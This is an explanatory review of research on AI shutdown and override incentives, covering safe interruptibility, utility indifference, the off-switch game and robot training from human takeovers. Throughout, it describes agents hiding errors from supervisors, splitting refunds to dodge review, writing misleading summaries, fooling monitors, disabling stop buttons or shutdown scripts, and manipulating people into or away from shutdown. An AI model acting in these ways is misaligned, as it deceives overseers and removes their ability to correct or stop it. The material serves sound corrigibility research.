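How much the agent escalates depends on what an escalation earns. Suppose an escalation scores 0 and carries no penalty, corrected cases earn nothing, and the agent's plan has probability q of being right. Showing the plan is then worth q − (1 − q)μ, which beats escalating when q is above μ/(1 + μ). The agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 20% if μ = 0.25, below 50% if μ = 1, and below 80% if μ = 4. This is a sensible use of μ, since it sets how sure the agent must be before it proposes anything. If an escalation scored 1, like a finished refund, the agent would do best to escalate everything.

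An agent can hide errors in simple ways. If nobody reviews refunds at night, it can leave doubtful cases until then. If supervisors only look at refunds above $100, it can split a large refund into several small ones.

The agent can also influence the supervisor's judgment, for example by writing summaries that make a doubtful plan look routine. Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that an agent can make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do real damage, which gives even a careful supervisor a good reason to leave it running. If the supervisor is a program, the agent may learn to fool it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

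An agent can avoid the stop signal by blocking it, disabling it or staying out of its reach. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews tests in which language models rewrote or disabled a script that was about to shut them down.

The designer could also penalize hiding. In the refund example the grader catches a hidden error in 2% of cases, so a penalty of ν for each one it catches reduces the value of paying without showing the plan to 0.98 − 0.02ν. If corrected cases earn nothing, showing the plan is better only when ν exceeds 9 at μ = 0, or 19 at μ = 1. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, object to this kind of repair in principle. An agent that gains by misleading people still has reason to search for forms of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They consider that search dangerous even if the designer expects it to fail, and would rather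 build a system that never has a reason to search.

The objection was meant for very capable agents that plan their deceptions. It also applies to simpler agents, though with less force, because training also searches, more crudely, by trying variations and keeping those that score well.

### Leaving interruptions out of what the agent learns

An agent still has a reason to avoid overrides when μ is zero, because an override usually makes it lose the reward for the unfinished task. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a human shuts it down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes,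 although the designer wanted the outdoor work more and never penalized overrides.

One solution is to keep interruptions from affecting what the agent learns. It relies on a difference between two standard training algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table that estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After every step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action just taken toward the reward received plus the estimated value of what comes next. For that value, Q-learning uses the estimate for the best action available next, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the estimate for the action that actually follows. When a supervisor forces that next action, any resulting loss of reward affects Sarsa's estimate for the previous action but not Q-learning's.

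Orseau and Armstrong prove that this matters with a two-room example. In the first room, the agent can take 1 point and move to the second, or take 0.9 and stay. In the second room, it can take another full point, but a supervisor may force it to choose an action worth nothing. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, always taking the full point is worth 2. If the supervisor interrupts at least half of the visits to the second room, that policy is worth less than 1.75, while staying in the first room is worth 1.8. Sarsa learns to avoid the second room, where a human can interrupt it, while Q-learning learns to enter it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa. Their version, Safe Sarsa, updates its estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy rather than the forced one, and in the limit it learns the same behavior as Q-learning.

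Langlois and Everitt extend the analysis to other training methods and to any mechanism that changes an agent's actions. Some methods, such as evolution strategies, compare whole policies by total reward and find the one that earns the most with the supervisor present. They can therefore produce agents that stay away from places where the supervisor intervenes, and also agents that adjust their immediate behavior to avoid triggering an intervention. Sarsa with forced actions gives agents a reason only for the first kind of avoidance. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that agents trained with this version of Sarsa try to disable the switch in Langlois and Everitt's off-switch test.

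Training a language agent on one score per episode seems closer to evolution strategies than to Q-learning, so the guarantee probably doesn't cover it. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage. Leike, Martic and colleagues write in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) that these methods are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes helps.

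Even for Q-learning, the proof requires the stop button to fail sometimes during training. If a human always stopped the robot at the same doorway, the robot would never find out what lies beyond it. The probability that a press works therefore has to start below 1 and approach 1 gradually. Under one schedule that the proof allows, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps.

An agent that ignores interruptions also doesn't learn from them, which is a more basic limitation. The refund agent would propose the same wrong refund every day, and the supervisor would have to cancel it every day. Langlois and Everitt note that an agent trained to ignore changes to its actions also won't learn to avoid damaging its own motors. The method makes sense when the human steps in for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, like the rain. It is the wrong choice when the override is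 a correction, which is what designers who train robots on human takeovers want the robot to learn from.

A robot that has learned to act as though nobody will ever switch it off won't prepare for planned interruptions. If the operator switches it off at 2 a.m. every night, it should put down what it is carrying at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that planned interruptions may require a completely different solution.

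### Paying the agent when a human stops it

Another approach is to compensate the agent for what an override takes away. Soares and colleagues study this in a model where the agent acts, the programmers choose whether to press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. The agent gets its normal reward if they don't press the button, and a fixed reward c if they press it and the agent shuts down.

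As a made-up example, suppose an undisturbed episode is worth 1, a stopped episode is worth c, and the programmers normally stop 20% of episodes. Normal behavior is then worth 0.8 + 0.2c on average. The agent can mislead the programmers so that they never stop it, but this reduces the value of an undisturbed episode to 0.95. Misleading them therefore earns more than normal behavior whenever c is below 0.75. The agent can also make itself look dangerous, which reduces the value of an undisturbed episode by the same amount and raises the share of stopped episodes to 60%. That is worth 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6c, which is more than normal behavior when c is above 1.05.

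Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds always exist. The agent will take an action that sacrifices some reward to make a press less likely if c is low enough, or to make one more likely if c is high enough. The less reward the agent has to sacrifice to manipulate the programmers, the closer together the two thresholds are. If it can both mislead and alarm them without sacrificing any reward, only c = 1 is safe. An override penalty amounts to setting c at −μ, well below the lower threshold.

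Setting the reward for an override too high may be more dangerous than setting it too low. An agent that can't press its own override button has to get a human to press it, and doing something harmful is a good way to do that. If the refund agent received a reward of 1.2 for each override and 1 for each correct refund, it would have reason to enter wrong amounts on purpose.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends building AI systems that want to be shut down, because such a system would switch itself off if it escaped human control, rather than harm anyone. Goldstein argues that the system's incentive to manipulate humans into pressing its off-button isn't so serious. The proposal looks most plausible for a system that can reach its own off-button and will simply press it, which isn't an option for a refund agent that earns its bonus only when a supervisor steps in.

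#### Utility indifference

Utility indifference sets the payoff automatically. When the programmers press the button, the agent receives the payoff it would have expected if they hadn't, adjusted for whatever shutting down is worth in itself. Soares and colleagues prove that in their model, this agent shuts down when told to and will not give up any payoff, however small, to change the probability of a press.

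Compensating the agent for button presses still leaves it with a reason to control when they happen. In their example, an agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 from watching the coin. The agent could build an arm that presses its own button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent earns 10 whenever the button is unpressed. Compensation for a press is also 10, so the agent now expects 10 rather than 5, whichever way the coin lands.

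The refund agent already has something like this arm in its supervisor. The supervisor cancels the wrong plans, so every plan that goes through is right and earns 1, and the compensation for an override is also 1. Showing the plan is now worth more than paying the refund without showing it (1 against 0.98), as the designer intended. But showing is worth 1 whether the agent gets 80% of its plans right or 8%, so the compensation has removed any reward for accuracy.

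Utility indifference also gives the agent no reason to keep the stop mechanism working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent won't make the small extra effort needed to have the machines halt on a shutdown command. This is true even if the shutdown reward includes a severe penalty for runaway machines, because the compensation grows to cover the loss.

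Carey and Everitt credit a later version, causal indifference, with solving this problem. It evaluates each action as if someone had set the shutdown instruction independently of anything the agent did. The agent then has reason to prepare for either instruction and to avoid building machines that can't be stopped, but it still has no reason to keep the human properly informed. For example, a refund agent of this kind could omit from its plan that the customer's name matched two accounts. Carey and Everitt surveyed the proposals in 2023 and found none that gave a system the right incentives in every plausible toy example.

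### Making the agent unsure what the human wants

In the methods above, an override is either a loss to make up for or an event to ignore. It can also be evidence that the agent was about to do something wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a robot that aims to maximize a human's utility, meaning how good the outcome is for that person, but doesn't know exactly what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of zero, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

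Suppose the robot believes an action has an 80% chance of being worth 1 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the human knows which case it is and decides rationally, proposing the action is worth 0.8, because the human stops it in the 20% of cases where it would be harmful. The first theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* shows more generally that, with a rational human, proposing is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the human.

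The result depends on the human's decision being related to the value of the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with lightning, which is as likely to switch the robot off when its action is good as when it is bad. If the human stopped the robot at random, either acting at once or switching itself off would always be at least as good for the robot as proposing the action.

An override penalty would weaken the robot's reason to propose an action before taking it. If the robot lost μ each time the human stopped it, proposing would be worth 0.8 − 0.2μ, and the robot would do better by acting at once if μ were greater than 1.

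Human mistakes have the same effect. If the human makes the wrong decision in a share e of cases, whether the action is good or bad, proposing is worth 0.8 − e, so it is worthwhile only when e is below 20%. The more confident the robot is that its action is good, the fewer mistakes it takes to make proposing not worthwhile. According to a corollary in the paper, a robot that is certain of the action's value should leave the decision to the human only if the human is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot should sometimes keep the decision to itself, and give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

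A robot can be confident and wrong. If it gives a harmful action a 99.9% chance of being good, acting at once seems to be worth 0.998. If the human errs 1% of the time, proposing the action seems to be worth only 0.989, so the robot doesn't ask, in a case where the human most needs to be able to stop it. Carey and Everitt's survey notes that agents of this type may ignore instructions when the human is less rational or when their own initial beliefs are inaccurate, in which case human instructions may fail to correct important errors.

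Soares and colleagues raised a similar objection earlier. If programmers tell a system to maximize people's internal satisfaction and leave it to work out what satisfies them, it may learn whether people prefer opiates or stimulants. But it would still resist being switched off when the programmers realized that they had described the goal badly, because it is uncertain only about what satisfies people, not about whether to maximize their satisfaction.

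The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent trained on a fixed reward formula with four terms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if an agent can't learn anything more about its reward function, its uncertainty makes no difference, because it behaves as if the average of the possible reward functions were the true one. To get the benefit, a designer has to build an agent that treats an override as information about what people want, not just as a loss of μ.

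### Neutrality about how long an episode lasts

A shutdown matters to an agent partly because it ends the episode early. The philosopher Elliott Thornley and colleagues have proposed training agents to prefer more reward to less among episodes of the same length, but to have no preference between a short episode and a long one.

One way to train this is to run short batches of episodes, with no memory carried between episodes. The training software scores each episode by the share of the reward available at that length that the agent collected, and reduces the score each time the agent repeats a length. Suppose a batch has two episodes, the agent does equally good work at either length, and a repeated length earns 0.9 instead of 1. Always choosing the long episode earns 1.9 per batch. Tossing a coin to choose between long and short earns 1.95 on average, because half of the batches contain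 one of each.

An agent trained this way still blocks the stop signal in about half of its training episodes if blocking the signal is what makes an episode long. The hope is that it won't give up time or money to do so. Where resisting a shutdown uses up time or money that the agent could have spent on its task, resisting lowers the reward at every episode length, and an agent with no preference between lengths gains nothing in return.

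However, making an agent neutral about episode length addresses only overrides that shorten the episode. A supervisor who corrects the amount of a refund doesn't end the episode. Showing the supervisor the plan can take as long as paying the refund unseen, and if corrected cases earn nothing, paying unseen is worth 0.98 and showing the plan at most 0.8. A length-neutral refund agent would therefore hide its errors just as readily. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study that cites Thornley as well as Orseau and Armstrong, Perez (2026) judges that research on the wider problem of resistance to interruption has made real progress but hasn't produced a robust solution.

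### Stop buttons in toy worlds

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, tested what happens when a learning agent can disable its own stop button. The agent moves on a small grid, earning 10 points for each step it spends in a blue cell, which stands for doing its job, and losing 1 for each step anywhere else. The reward contains no override penalty. A simulated human walks around the grid and presses a red button on passing it, which lets the human steer the agent away from the blue cell for a while. The agent can disable the button if it goes to the button's cell first. It trains by Q-learning for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

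| Case | Score per trial | Agent disables the button |
|---|---|---|
| The human never presses it | 9,967 | No |
| The human presses it only after training | 5,655 | No |
| The human presses it during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| A simulation hides the interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| A simulation hides them, but the agent returns to the real grid at once | 9,758 | No |

The second and third cases differ only in when the interruptions begin. If they begin after training, the agent accepts each one, walks back to the blue cell and loses over 4,000 points per trial. If they begin while the agent is still learning, it learns that it can avoid this loss by disabling the button, and it then scores 22 points less than in an undisturbed trial.

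This seems to contradict the proof that Q-learning ignores interruptions. The likely explanation is that the proof applies only if an interruption looks like the agent's own choice of a different action. In the button world, the agent probably observes that it was in the blue cell and is now somewhere else, and it learns from this as it would from any other feature of the grid. If so, whether a Q-learning robot resists its stop button could depend on how an engineer connects the button to the software.

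Riedl and Harrison's solution, in the fourth case, is to deceive the agent. Pressing the button connects its sensors and motors to a simulation in which it is still sitting in the blue cell and earning points, while the human steers the real machine. When the human lets go, a copy of the agent that cannot learn moves the machine back to the blue cell, and the learning agent returns to the real grid only after that. This is a kind of compensation, but nobody has to calculate the amount, because the simulation keeps giving the agent the points it was already earning. The 9,967 points overstate the work done, since the machine was away from the blue cell for 263 of the 1,000 steps.

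Without the copy, in the fifth case, the agent has to walk back itself and loses points on the way. Disabling the button would have earned it more, 9,945 instead of 9,758, but it never learned to in 10,000 trials with 50 presses each. Riedl and Harrison then moved the button one cell and removed the penalty for being outside the blue cell. The agent without the copy now disabled the button every time, while the agent with the copy still never did. An agent with an incentive to resist may not learn how during training, but a small change to the layout can be enough for it to learn.

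The paper does not claim to prove that the method always works. Its test grid has only one source of reward and is trivial to simulate, while a robot with cameras would need a far more convincing simulation of its surroundings. If the task were easier in the simulation than in reality, the agent could learn to seek interruptions. The method also fails if the agent can inspect and rewrite the code that switches its sensors to the simulation.

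#### The off-switch gridworld

Leike and colleagues built an off-switch task as one of several small safety tests. An agent has to pass through a narrow corridor to reach a goal on a grid. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of stopping the agent there for the rest of the episode. The agent can prevent this by first stepping on a button, which makes the trip longer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the task and gives the scores as 42 for the direct route when nothing stops the agent and 38 for the route over the button.

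An agent that gets stuck ends with −100, so the direct route averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29. Even without an override penalty, the agent therefore scores 67 points more on average by pressing the button. The designer would have to give the agent 134 points for each interruption to make it indifferent, which would raise the direct route's average to 38. Above 142 points, the agent would score more by getting stuck in the corridor than by reaching the goal. The safe range, from 134 to 142 points, is narrow because pressing the button takes only four extra steps.

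The test measures safety with a second score, hidden from the agent, that counts only the episodes without an interruption. The direct route scores higher on this measure, 42 to 38. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect and can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming. They ran two deep-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on all the tasks. Both learned to earn the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden scores in the group of tasks that includes the off switch. Leike and colleagues had expected this, because neither agent had a mechanism for handling such problems.

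They chose grids because a grid makes the learning problem easy and leaves few other explanations for a result. In their view, an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a world this simple is also unlikely to be safe in a complicated one. Safe behavior in a grid is much weaker evidence that an algorithm will be safe elsewhere. For example, the fifth agent in the button world left the button alone until Riedl and Harrison changed the layout and the rewards.

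Gridworlds also leave out most of what an override penalty could teach a refund agent. Neither gridworld has a supervisor who reads plans or a grader who misses errors, so the agent can avoid an override only by avoiding or disabling the stop mechanism. Researchers have begun to give these tasks to language models, as in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026). *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* also translates its gridworlds into office work, such as migrating a database or handling support tickets, where an agent has more ways to hide a mistake.

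## Robots and cars trained on human takeovers

People usually supervise robots and self-driving cars during training and take over when the machine is about to fail. A takeover shows when the person lost confidence in the machine and what the person did instead. Older methods train the machine mainly on what the person did. In DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an expert supplies the right action for each situation the machine reaches, and the machine learns to copy it. HG-DAgger lets the expert take over instead, and the machine learns to copy those corrections.

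A robot or car that copies a human's correction can learn the wrong behavior. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies this driver learns to slam on the brakes instead of learning not to get so close. They argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Their method, reinforcement learning via intervention feedback (RLIF), therefore bases its reward only on when people take over.

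### A reward made only of takeovers

When the operator takes over at step t, RLIF gives −1 to the machine's action at step t − 1. Every other step gets 0, even if it completes the task. Of the four terms in the general formula, only the override penalty μH remains. The size of μ does not affect which policy is best, because the reward has no other terms.

The learning algorithm carries the penalty back to earlier actions. Luo and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99, so an action that leads to the −1 ten steps later is worth about −0.90. The car in the example would learn to avoid the fast approach as well as what it did just before the driver braked. The operator's actions also go into the training data, but the robot can learn better ones.

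A robot that never moved would also score 0 if the operator left it alone, so the operator has to take over from a stalled robot as well as a dangerous one. In effect, the operator's judgment serves as the task reward, which the formula leaves out.

#### Simulated operators

To test this, Luo and colleagues built simulated operators with two parts, a judge that decided when to take over and a corrector that chose the actions afterward. The operator took over with 95% probability if the judge rated the corrector's action clearly above the robot's, and with 5% probability otherwise. For comparison, other simulated operators took over at random times.

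The tasks were turning a pen with a robotic hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. The table shows scores averaged over three correctors of different skill. The pen scores are success rates in percent. On the other two tasks, a score of 100 matches a reference expert.

| Task | RLIF, judged takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | DAgger | Copying the initial demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
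| Pen | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 | 40.9 | 54.1 |
| Walking | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 | 30.3 | 44.5 |
| Hopping | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 | 42.9 | 64.8 |

Random takeovers cut the pen score by more than half, so the timing of takeovers must contain information about the task. RLIF's advantage over copying is largest when the corrector is bad. With a corrector that scores about 20 at walking, RLIF scores 102.9 and HG-DAgger scores 11.9. With the best walking corrector, in one comparison, a version of HG-DAgger with random takeovers scores 112.7 and RLIF scores 109.0.

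Another experiment varied the judge and the corrector separately on the walking task. The best judge and best corrector together scored 109. Switching to the worst corrector lowered the score to 103, and then switching to the worst judge as well lowered it to 34. For this method, an operator's judgment about when to step in matters much more than their driving skill.

Takeovers probably don't explain the whole result. Under the simulated rule, a robot that copied a bad corrector exactly would trigger takeovers only 5% of the time, so a robot doesn't have to walk well to avoid them. The training data also began with 10 to 50 recordings of skilled performance, depending on the task, all labelled 0. These recordings probably steered training toward skilled behavior from the start, which would explain how the hopping robot scored 90.9 with random takeovers.

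#### A real robot arm

Luo and colleagues then trained a real seven-joint arm to work from camera images on two tasks: fitting a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and hooking a piece of cloth and pulling it open. A reward based on takeovers is especially convenient for the cloth task because it is hard to write a program that recognizes an unfolded cloth. The operator supervised with a 3D mouse. Touching it gave the operator control of the arm and assigned a reward of −1 to the step before.

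Starting from five mediocre demonstrations, the arm reached 100% success on the peg after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes. On the cloth, it reached 95% after seven rounds. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so the results are promising but imprecise. An arm that failed 10% of the time would still succeed in all 20 trials about one time in eight.

### What the operator has to get right

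Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how bad the trained policy can be, given an assumption about the operator. If the machine's action is worse than the expert's by more than a tolerance δ, the operator takes over with probability β. Otherwise the probability is 1 − β. The assumption is that β is greater than 0.5, and that neither the corrector's policy nor the reference policy behind the judge's ratings would itself give the operator reason to take over. Then

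$$V^{*} - V \;\le\; \min\bigl(V^{*} - V_{\text{ref}},\; V^{*} - V_{\text{exp}}\bigr) + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

V* is the value of the best possible policy and V is the value of the trained policy, both measured by the true task reward. V_ref and V_exp are the values of the reference policy and the corrector's policy. ε measures how often the trained policy disagrees with them, and γ is the discount factor.

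So the trained policy is at most δε/(1 − γ) worse than the better of the two. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. With δ = 0.1 and disagreement in half of all situations, the trained policy is at most 5 points worse. The corresponding limit for DAgger includes the corrector's value but not the judge's, so a bad corrector makes that limit useless even when the judge is excellent.

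Takeovers teach the machine to prefer good actions only if β is above 0.5. At β = 0.95, a good action avoids a takeover 95% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time. At β = 0.6, those rates are 60% and 40%, so good actions still score higher, but the machine needs more data to learn the difference. At 0.5, both earn the same reward, and below 0.5 the machine learns to prefer bad actions.

In practice, operator errors that follow a pattern are worse than scattered ones. If a safety driver grabs the wheel at every roundabout, however well the car is driving, the car can improve its score by avoiding roundabouts but not by driving better at them. The warehouse robot that stayed indoors because of the rain did the same kind of thing. If the operator can't see a fault, such as a gripper squeezing a part too hard, the action that causes it gets 0, so the robot isn't trained to stop.

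The proof also assumes that training finds the best policy for the takeover reward. A neural network learning from camera images may not.

### Where the penalty goes and how large it is

Other systems combine takeover penalties with additional training signals, so the size of the penalty matters again. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, trained simulated cars to turn left across traffic and to keep moving in a highway jam. The reward includes +10 for finishing, −10 for a crash and −10 for a takeover.

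The penalty applies only to the first step of a takeover, because the human is driving after that. The simulation runs at ten steps per second, so penalizing every step would subtract 300 points for a three-second takeover, 30 times the penalty for a crash.

RLIF penalizes the machine's last action before a takeover, but Wu and colleagues penalize the first step under human control, so in the training data the −10 is assigned to the human's action. This lowers the system's value estimate for that action even when it is a good correction. Their method also trains the car to copy human actions directly, which should counteract the problem.

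In their appendix, Wu and colleagues claim that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because it can be written as potential-based shaping. They give unacceptable states a negative potential, so the car loses points when it enters one. A true potential would also return those points when the car leaves, but the proof omits that step. Wu and colleagues doubt another of the proof's assumptions, that people judge the same situation the same way every time, since attention varies and people differ. If the penalty did leave the best policy unchanged, it would give the car no lasting reason to need fewer human takeovers.

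They report that the penalty helped in both tasks, but they show this only in learning curves and give no numbers. Two of the methods they compare with their own also penalize takeovers, so the main results can't isolate the penalty's effect.

One of their tests bears on timing. A program that imitated a person intervened, and they replaced a third of its corrections with random actions while keeping the conditions for a takeover the same. With one of the older methods, the car then drove 2.1% less far on average before finishing or crashing, and with the other it drove 3.6% farther. Bad corrections therefore did little harm as long as the timing stayed good, which fits the results with separate judges and correctors.

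#### Scaling the penalty by disagreement

A fixed penalty treats a slight correction like an emergency stop. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, scale it instead by how far the human's action differs from the car's. Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for the pedals, which can be drawn as an arrow. The cost of a takeover is

$$C = 1 - \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the car's arrow and the human's. If the car accelerates straight ahead and the human brakes, the cost is 2. If a nervous human takes over and then does almost the same as the car, the cost is close to 0. The cosine ignores the length of the arrows, however. A human who eases off from full throttle to a tenth of it adds no cost at all, even if the car was going much too fast.

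As in Wu's method, only the first step of a takeover is penalized. The car gets no reward for progress or reaching the destination. It learns to give high values to the actions a human chose and low values to those a human rejected, and the takeover penalty is subtracted from these values.

One experienced driver supervised the simulated car for about 65 minutes and controlled roughly a quarter of its 30,000 steps. Huang and colleagues then tested the car and versions trained differently on new routes without supervision.

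| Training | Reaches the destination |
|---|---|
| Takeover cost scaled by disagreement | 85% |
| Fixed cost of 1 per takeover | 2% |
| No takeover cost | 2% |
| Scaled cost, but fewer and longer takeovers | 40% |

With the fixed penalty, the car learned to stay where it started. Huang and colleagues suggest that badly timed takeovers caused this, but the job they gave the driver may also have contributed. The driver took over on seeing danger, and a parked car isn't in danger, so the car could avoid the penalty completely by staying parked. This is another case of the inaction trap, but here the operator could have prevented it by also taking over when the car wouldn't move.

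Without a penalty for human takeovers, the car drove toward the edge of the road. The method had trained it to assign high value to the human's actions, which gave it an incentive to get into situations where the human would take over. An agent that gets too much reward for being shut down has the same kind of incentive to cause trouble so that someone stops it.

Huang and colleagues ran each of these variants only once, so the exact percentages could easily change in a repeat run. But they note that earlier researchers had also seen the parked car and the car that headed for the edge.

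The main benefit of the human was fewer crashes during training, because a takeover protects the car immediately, whatever the car learns from it. The supervised car had about 30 collisions while learning. A car trained without a human, on a reward that subtracted a fixed penalty for each collision, had about 2,780, and a Lagrangian version had about 1,980. After training, the difference was much smaller. The supervised car averaged 0.76 collisions per test episode, compared with 0.87 for the car trained with the fixed penalty and 0.03 for the human driver.

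#### Spreading the penalty and capping it

An operator needs time to notice a problem and react, so the robot's mistake may come earlier than its last action before the takeover. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, therefore spread the penalty for a takeover over the three preceding steps. Their robot arm starts with a policy that imitates 20 demonstrations, and training adds a second policy that makes small corrections to the first.

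Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 2. A takeover subtracts 0.05 points at the step just before it, 0.03 one step earlier and 0.018 at the step before that. At seven steps per second, these three steps cover about 0.4 seconds, which allows for the operator's reaction time but doesn't reach mistakes made much earlier.

Only the first two takeovers in an episode count. The cap is meant to keep a difficult episode with many takeovers from losing more points than success could earn. It makes little difference at these weights, because it would take more than 100 takeovers to cancel one success. It would matter far more with Wu's weights, where a single takeover cancels a success.

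On the easiest task, fitting a peg into a hole, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the takeover penalty, the arm succeeded 92% of the time after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help. That is a surprisingly large effect for a penalty that can't exceed 0.196 points per episode. The penalty can hardly have changed what was worth doing, since a success with two takeovers scores about 9.8 and a failure scores −2. More likely, it helped the training algorithm identify the moments where things went wrong, in a task whose other rewards arrive only at the end.

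So a takeover penalty can be useful even if it doesn't realistically reflect the value of the operator's time. Designers who want the robot to give up some success to bother people less would need a much larger weight, and would then risk teaching the robot to do nothing.

Iavorskaia and colleagues removed the whole penalty in this comparison. They didn't compare three steps with one or test the method without the cap, so the benefit of either choice is unknown. Copying the human's corrections mattered more than the penalty, since the arm reached only 20% without copying. Luo's arm learned to insert a peg without copying, so its benefit must depend on the rest of the method.

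### Charging a second agent for the help

A takeover penalty normally applies to the robot, which may respond by avoiding difficult situations. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) leaves the robot's reward unchanged and instead penalizes a second agent, which decides who controls the arm. This agent can let the robot's own policy continue, call a controller that steers the arm back toward a recorded demonstration, or call a program that carries out the task as a series of planned movements. A human can still override all of them.

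The second agent receives the task reward the arm collects while the controller it chose is running. It loses a fixed amount each time it calls one of the two automatic helpers, plus an amount that grows with how long any controller runs. If success is worth 1, each call subtracts 0.1 and all controllers run for the same time, then calling a helper increases the expected reward only when it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. As the robot improves, fewer situations meet that condition, so the agent calls the helpers less often.

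If the second agent nearly always succeeds when it helps, the robot might never get to practice. The training software therefore forces the second agent to leave the robot alone for certain periods. These periods get longer when the robot keeps up with the recorded demonstration and stays near its path several times in a row, and shorter when the robot strays too far.

On five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the arm succeeded in 89.7% of trials on average, compared with 83.7% for the best earlier systems in the comparison. The average human intervention rate was 0.77%, compared with 14% for the best automated alternative and 54% for HIL-SERL, which relies on a human operator.

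The 0.77% counts only human interventions. Most of the robot's help came from the automatic helpers, which need either a successful demonstration to follow or a workable plan and a good estimate of where the objects are. Comparing complete systems also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty for calling a helper.

### Distance driven and crashes accepted

A designer can also reward the absence of takeovers. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall and colleagues rewarded a car for the distance it travelled without the safety driver intervening. A parked car earns nothing under this reward, so it would have given the fixed-penalty car in Huang's experiment an incentive to drive.

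Nobody has to choose a penalty weight for this reward, because after a takeover the car loses the distance it would otherwise have covered. That loss is large at the beginning of a long road and almost nothing near the end, even if the mistake was equally dangerous. The reward also doesn't depend on how the car drives, as long as the safety driver tolerates it.

Most driving rewards add up several terms, usually including a crash penalty, and the weights imply a crash rate that the designer would accept. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Knox and colleagues used this implied rate to audit published reward functions. Their method compares the scores for a completed drive, a crash and a car that stays where it is, then finds the crash probability below which attempting the drive scores higher than staying put. Converting that probability to distance driven per crash allows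 a comparison with human drivers.

According to Huang and colleagues, the audit applied this check and seven others to papers from leading venues and found flaws in nearly all of the rewards. They also cite a survey of expert practitioners in which 92% said they designed rewards by trial and error and 89% said their own reward was suboptimal.

Wu's reward for the left turn shows how the crash-rate check works. Without its speed term, a completed turn earns 10, a crash −10 and staying put 0. If the chance of a crash is p, attempting the turn is worth

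$$10(1-p) - 10p = 10 - 20p$$

which is positive for any p below 50%. The turn is about 21 meters long, so these weights would accept a crash roughly every 40 meters.

The speed term makes this worse. At every step, the car loses points equal to the difference between its speed and a target of 5 meters per second, so a stationary car loses 5 points per step, or 50 per second. Under the formula as printed, a car that waits half a second for a gap in traffic loses 25 points, while the difference between finishing the turn and crashing is only 20. The software may scale the term differently, and Wu and colleagues chose the reward for comparing algorithms, not for real roads. Their best car still covered the full distance in its tests, so a reward that implies an absurd crash rate doesn't always produce a reckless driver. That car had also learned from human corrections, which the crash-rate check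 doesn't take into account.

Raising the crash penalty is an impractical fix. If success earned 10 points, a designer who wanted to accept at most one crash in 100,000 kilometers of such turns would have to set the penalty at about 48 million points. An inexperienced car would then fall into the inaction trap, and a car that rarely crashed would have few chances to learn from the penalty.

Takeovers are more useful for training than crashes because they happen earlier and much more often. A safety driver might step in hundreds of times before a car has one serious accident, and each takeover provides some information about what the car did wrong.

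### Machines that work in plain view

A takeover penalty mainly pushes a supervised robot arm to improve. The operator of the peg-insertion arm watches every attempt, so the arm can't avoid takeovers by hiding its mistakes, as the refund agent can.

An agent can have bad incentives even when a person can see what it does. Huang's car without a takeover cost headed for the edge of the road in full view of the driver. Supervision also doesn't guarantee that the agent will use the intended method. One task in Iavorskaia and colleagues' experiments was to insert a lid edge first. After training with human takeovers, the HIL-SERL robot pushed the lid straight through the opening in 16% of test runs, which could damage the parts.

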